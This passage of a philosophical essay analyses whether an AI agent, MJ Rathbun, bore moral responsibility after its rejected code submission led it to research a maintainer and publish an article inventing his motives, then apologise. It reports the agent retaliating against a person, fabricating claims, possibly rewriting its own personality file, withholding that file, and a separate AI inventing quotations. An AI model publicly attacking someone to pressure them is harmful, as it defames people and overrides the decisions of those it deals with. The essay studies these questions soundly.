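From Shambaugh's side, the article is the moral contribution, if the agent is a responsible one. The maintainers' objections are the moral address, and the apology is the account. But the article also has the form of blame. In the agent's version, Shambaugh began the exchange by closing the submission out of prejudice, the agent used the article to demand an answer from him, and the maintainers gave one when they explained their policy. The truce then looks a little like Daphne admitting that she had misjudged Leslie.

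The article's blame was a poor fit for what Shambaugh had done. The maintainers accept new code only if a human who understands it is involved, because checking submissions takes volunteers' time. This task was also meant to teach beginners. If Shambaugh had rejected good code to protect his own standing, the agent or its operator would have had grounds for complaint, but hardly for a public essay on his psychology.

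Shambaugh didn't respond quite as Daphne did. He says he wrote his long reply in the thread mostly for future agents that might read the page, and his blog post for everyone else. He told the operator he wasn't upset. He found it "funny, almost endearing" to watch AI agents get angry, but thought terror was the appropriate response to the incident as a whole. He seems mostly to have taken the objective attitude, which allows fear but doesn't settle whether the agent was a fit target of blame.

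### Whether the article was the agent's own

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person did it all. The submission, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced its long articles faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's own writing contains spelling mistakes and reads quite differently from the articles.

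These estimates come from one careful person, who was also the target. The operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time in those 59 hours, and nobody else has seen the messages. In a statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article beforehand. Shambaugh quotes one clause of it as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the rest of the statement suggests that the operator left out a "not". Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent, and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as machines.

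If the agent did act alone, we still have to say what "the agent" is. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. So outsiders don't know which model wrote the article, and a different one may have written the apology. The agent's files were more stable. OpenClaw agents read a description of their personality called SOUL.md, and according to MJ Rathbun's copy, the agent would wake up fresh each session, with its files as its memory. As with Robin, the best candidate is the whole agent, with its character and records.

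SOUL.md might give the agent an excuse, since it called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. But under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it also said "Don't be an asshole." A clerk who insults a customer on the boss's orders can point to the order, but MJ Rathbun had been encouraged to be combative and told not to be nasty, and the article broke that rule. Shambaugh also found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's training. The file described a character in plain English, and the agent acted accordingly.

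It isn't clear who wrote the most combative lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the agent added that line after reading and rewriting its own description, it did more than Robin did to make its character its own. But small edits can also build up without anyone deciding on the result, which Shambaugh calls a "random walk".

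The article was therefore probably the agent's own, though by Shambaugh's odds there is about a one-in-four chance that it wasn't. Either way, the operator is responsible for running an agent with this character and hardly watching it.

### Whether publishing it was an act

The agent read up on Shambaugh, wrote about him, published the article and put the link where he would see it. The simplest explanation for all these steps is the one Shambaugh believes, that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. On an interpretationist view, that is enough for the agent to have acted with a purpose. Frankish's chat game can account for the angry prose, but less easily for the research or the link.

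If a person published an essay half an hour after a rejection, we would think they had lost their temper, but the timing is weaker evidence about MJ Rathbun. It blogged about everything because its operator had told it to, and Longterm Wiki counts 26 posts in five days, so an article after a rejection was routine. The agent departed from its routine by making one man the subject and inventing his motives.

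We can therefore answer yes to the second question on most views that accept that machines can act. Keshet would answer no, and someone who agrees with him should stop here and treat the episode as a harmful malfunction, for which the operator may be to blame.

### Whether it showed disregard

On the desire account, as Altehenger and colleagues apply it to Tesber, we ask whether a lack of concern for Shambaugh explains what the agent did. It seems to. In its first article, the agent treated his reputation as a way to get the code accepted, and in its second it listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned. An agent that cared about him for his own sake would have had a reason not to speculate publicly about his insecurities, whatever it thought of the policy.

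The concern also has to be one the agent could easily have had. When the agent told the operator about the negative comments, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The apology was more professional than the attack. If those five words were enough to produce the change, the agent could easily have behaved more mildly.

But if a short instruction could replace the agent's hostility with politeness, the agent probably had no lasting desire to hurt Shambaugh. Both the hostility and the politeness may have come from a more basic readiness to act as its instructions and surroundings suggested. The desire account therefore supports the charge that the agent lacked good will, but not that it had ill will.

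The judgement account leads to much the same conclusion. The agent wrote about fairness at length but apparently didn't count the harm to Shambaugh as a reason against publishing. It may have misunderstood the policy, which would excuse its complaint about discrimination. But that misunderstanding wouldn't excuse making up facts about a named man, just as it wouldn't excuse a journalist for doing so.

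Shoemaker's account leads to a different verdict because he looks for emotions. The only sign of anger is the angry writing, and one reader of Shambaugh's post thought the article was a standard "callout" with the details filled in. In many such pieces online, somebody exposes a gatekeeper and promises to fight on. A model that has learned the form can write indignantly without feeling indignation. So on this account nobody has shown that the agent bore Shambaugh ill will.

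McKenna would accept much of the evidence for the first verdict but also ask whether the agent appreciated the regard that others expected of it. If an agent can disregard someone without that appreciation, as Talbert and others believe, MJ Rathbun disregarded Shambaugh, and we can fairly call what it did callous. Otherwise, we don't yet know whether it disregarded him. The two verdicts share the same account of what the agent did and the aims that explain it, and differ only on whether disregard requires that appreciation.

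### What the apology was worth

MJ Rathbun wrote as if it met McKenna's condition of moral sense. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and demanded that he judge code on its merits, which is much more evidence than an obliging assistant like Robin gives us. But a person who sincerely blames someone usually wants to know whether the charge is true. The agent decided what Shambaugh's motives were without asking him, even though the note closing its submission had pointed to a discussion of the reasons.

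The agent did better in its apology. It accurately described the article as "inappropriate and personal," and Longterm Wiki reports that the agent also admitted breaking the project's code of conduct. Shambaugh says it made no other attacks. If a colleague wrote the same words after a bad afternoon and didn't do it again, most people would let the matter drop.

But the agent's operator had told it how to behave, and we don't know whether that message came before the apology. If it did, the agent may have given Shambaugh the right words because of the operator's message and not because of his complaint, much as a small boy says sorry to his sister because his father is standing there.

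The article is also a problem. Shambaugh writes that it stayed up after the apology. According to Longterm Wiki, someone later removed or renamed it, and both accounts could be true if this happened after a delay. A man who apologises for an insulting poster but leaves it on the wall either hasn't understood what was wrong with it or doesn't care. The agent might not have connected the apology with the article, because removing the article was a separate task that nobody had given it.

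The post about feeling discriminated against is weaker evidence against the apology than it seems. People often apologise for how they complained but still believe the complaint, as when someone is sorry for shouting at a landlord but still thinks the rent increase was unfair. The agent may have been rejecting the maintainers' justification, which is a legitimate move in a moral conversation. Or the agent may have returned to the subject because its files contained an article about it.

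It could at least answer some questions about itself, and it told users who asked that it was an AI. But according to Longterm Wiki, it refused to share SOUL.md, the document most likely to explain its conduct. It published a version of the file only near the end. It did poorly even by Tigard's more modest standard of answerability.

Contribution, address and account all seem to be present in the exchange, but nobody has shown that the agent took the complaints as claims on it and not just as negative feedback, so on McKenna's theory the question of its will also remains open. It is much easier to judge the operator, who left an agent to deal with strangers, didn't read what it published about them, and kept it running for days after the attack. Shambaugh calls the operator's apology half-hearted. The operator was able to understand his complaint but mostly avoided having to answer it by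 staying anonymous.

### If the operator had ordered it, or someone had asked for it

Suppose the operator, annoyed by the rejection, had told MJ Rathbun to write something vicious about Shambaugh and post it. The article could have the same words and links, but it would express the operator's contempt, and the operator would owe the apology. An apology the agent produced on its own would be a bit like one from the operator's secretary. How much the agent's compliance showed about the agent would depend on what it would refuse to write, as with Robin and the shop's cruel instructions.

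Shambaugh says that the exact scenario ultimately doesn't matter, because personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. In his first post he compares agents that merely play characters to a burglar who is just "trying out the lifestyle". He is right if we are deciding whether to guard against such attacks. But the scenario matters a great deal for blame, because in one case a person with a grudge is hiding behind a machine, and in the other the only wrongdoer may be someone who was negligent.

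In another version, a novelist is writing about a programmer who turns away an AI agent. She asks a chatbot for the most insulting article the agent could write, and it returns the same text with an invented name for the programmer. Nobody has anything to resent, because the chatbot has only supplied an example of an insult, so the second question has a different answer here.

If she asks for an article with invented facts about the real Shambaugh, the chatbot has some reason to refuse, because the article could easily become public. If it writes the article anyway and she publishes it, most of the blame is hers. The chatbot would have been about as careless as a printer who doesn't read what he prints, assuming a chatbot can be careless.

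### Why the article looked like a fit of temper

Readers disagreed about the agent. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog saw "a conscious mind having feelings" and praised it for taking responsibility afterwards. Another thought it was obviously a person pretending to be a bot. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that a first-person complaint can win sympathy before anyone has checked who or what wrote it.

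In a person, replying within half an hour suggests anger, publishing suggests a decision to escalate, and apologising suggests remorse. Each of MJ Rathbun's acts has a more ordinary explanation. It checked its mentions on a schedule, it blogged about everything, and its operator had told it to be more professional. These explanations don't rule out something like anger or regret, but they remove most of our reason for inferring it.

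The opposite impression, that nobody did anything wrong because it was only a bot, is also misleading. The experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* suggests that people can condemn an AI without thinking any worse of the humans behind it. Readers of the article could easily argue about whether MJ Rathbun was angry and forget to ask about the operator who had left it running. Dismissing the agent corrects this mistake only if they then turn to the operator.

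In the same week as the attack, the news site Ars Technica reported on it and attributed to Shambaugh sentences he had never written. He guesses that the journalists had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks such programs, and that it made some up. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records, retracted the story. Nobody suggested that this AI had anything against Shambaugh, because its inventions didn't sound hostile. The hostile tone of MJ Rathbun's article is a reason to look for disregard, but the invented details alone are not, since language models also invent things about people in friendly prose.

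### Records that would allow a firmer verdict

The operator's messages, with their times, would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether anyone ordered the attack and whether the apology came before or after the advice to be professional. The AI Incident Database lists the underlying model as unidentified, so we would also need to know which model wrote each post. The companies whose models the operator used may still have parts of this information, but none would have all of it.

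A version history of SOUL.md would help show whether the agent itself added the instruction not to stand down. The agent was instructed to tell its user whenever it edited the file, so the operator may have received messages about any changes. The steps the model wrote out before composing the article would also help, though they may not reflect its actual reasoning.

We could still learn most of what we need to know about the agent's will from an experiment, because SOUL.md is public. A tester could build 100 copies of the agent, give each the same rejection, and count the attacks. She could then repeat the test after deleting the line "Don't stand down", or keep the file and change the model. If 40 copies attacked with the line and only 1 without it, the line would explain most of the hostility, and it would matter a good deal who had written it. If 40 attacked either way, she would look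 next at the model.

To test the apology, she could divide the copies that attacked into two groups, sending one only the maintainers' objections and the other only the operator's message about being professional. If copies in the first group apologised and took the article down, the objections themselves would have prompted them. If only the second group apologised, the agent had been doing as it was told. She would also need to test the agent with a false complaint from someone it had never written about.
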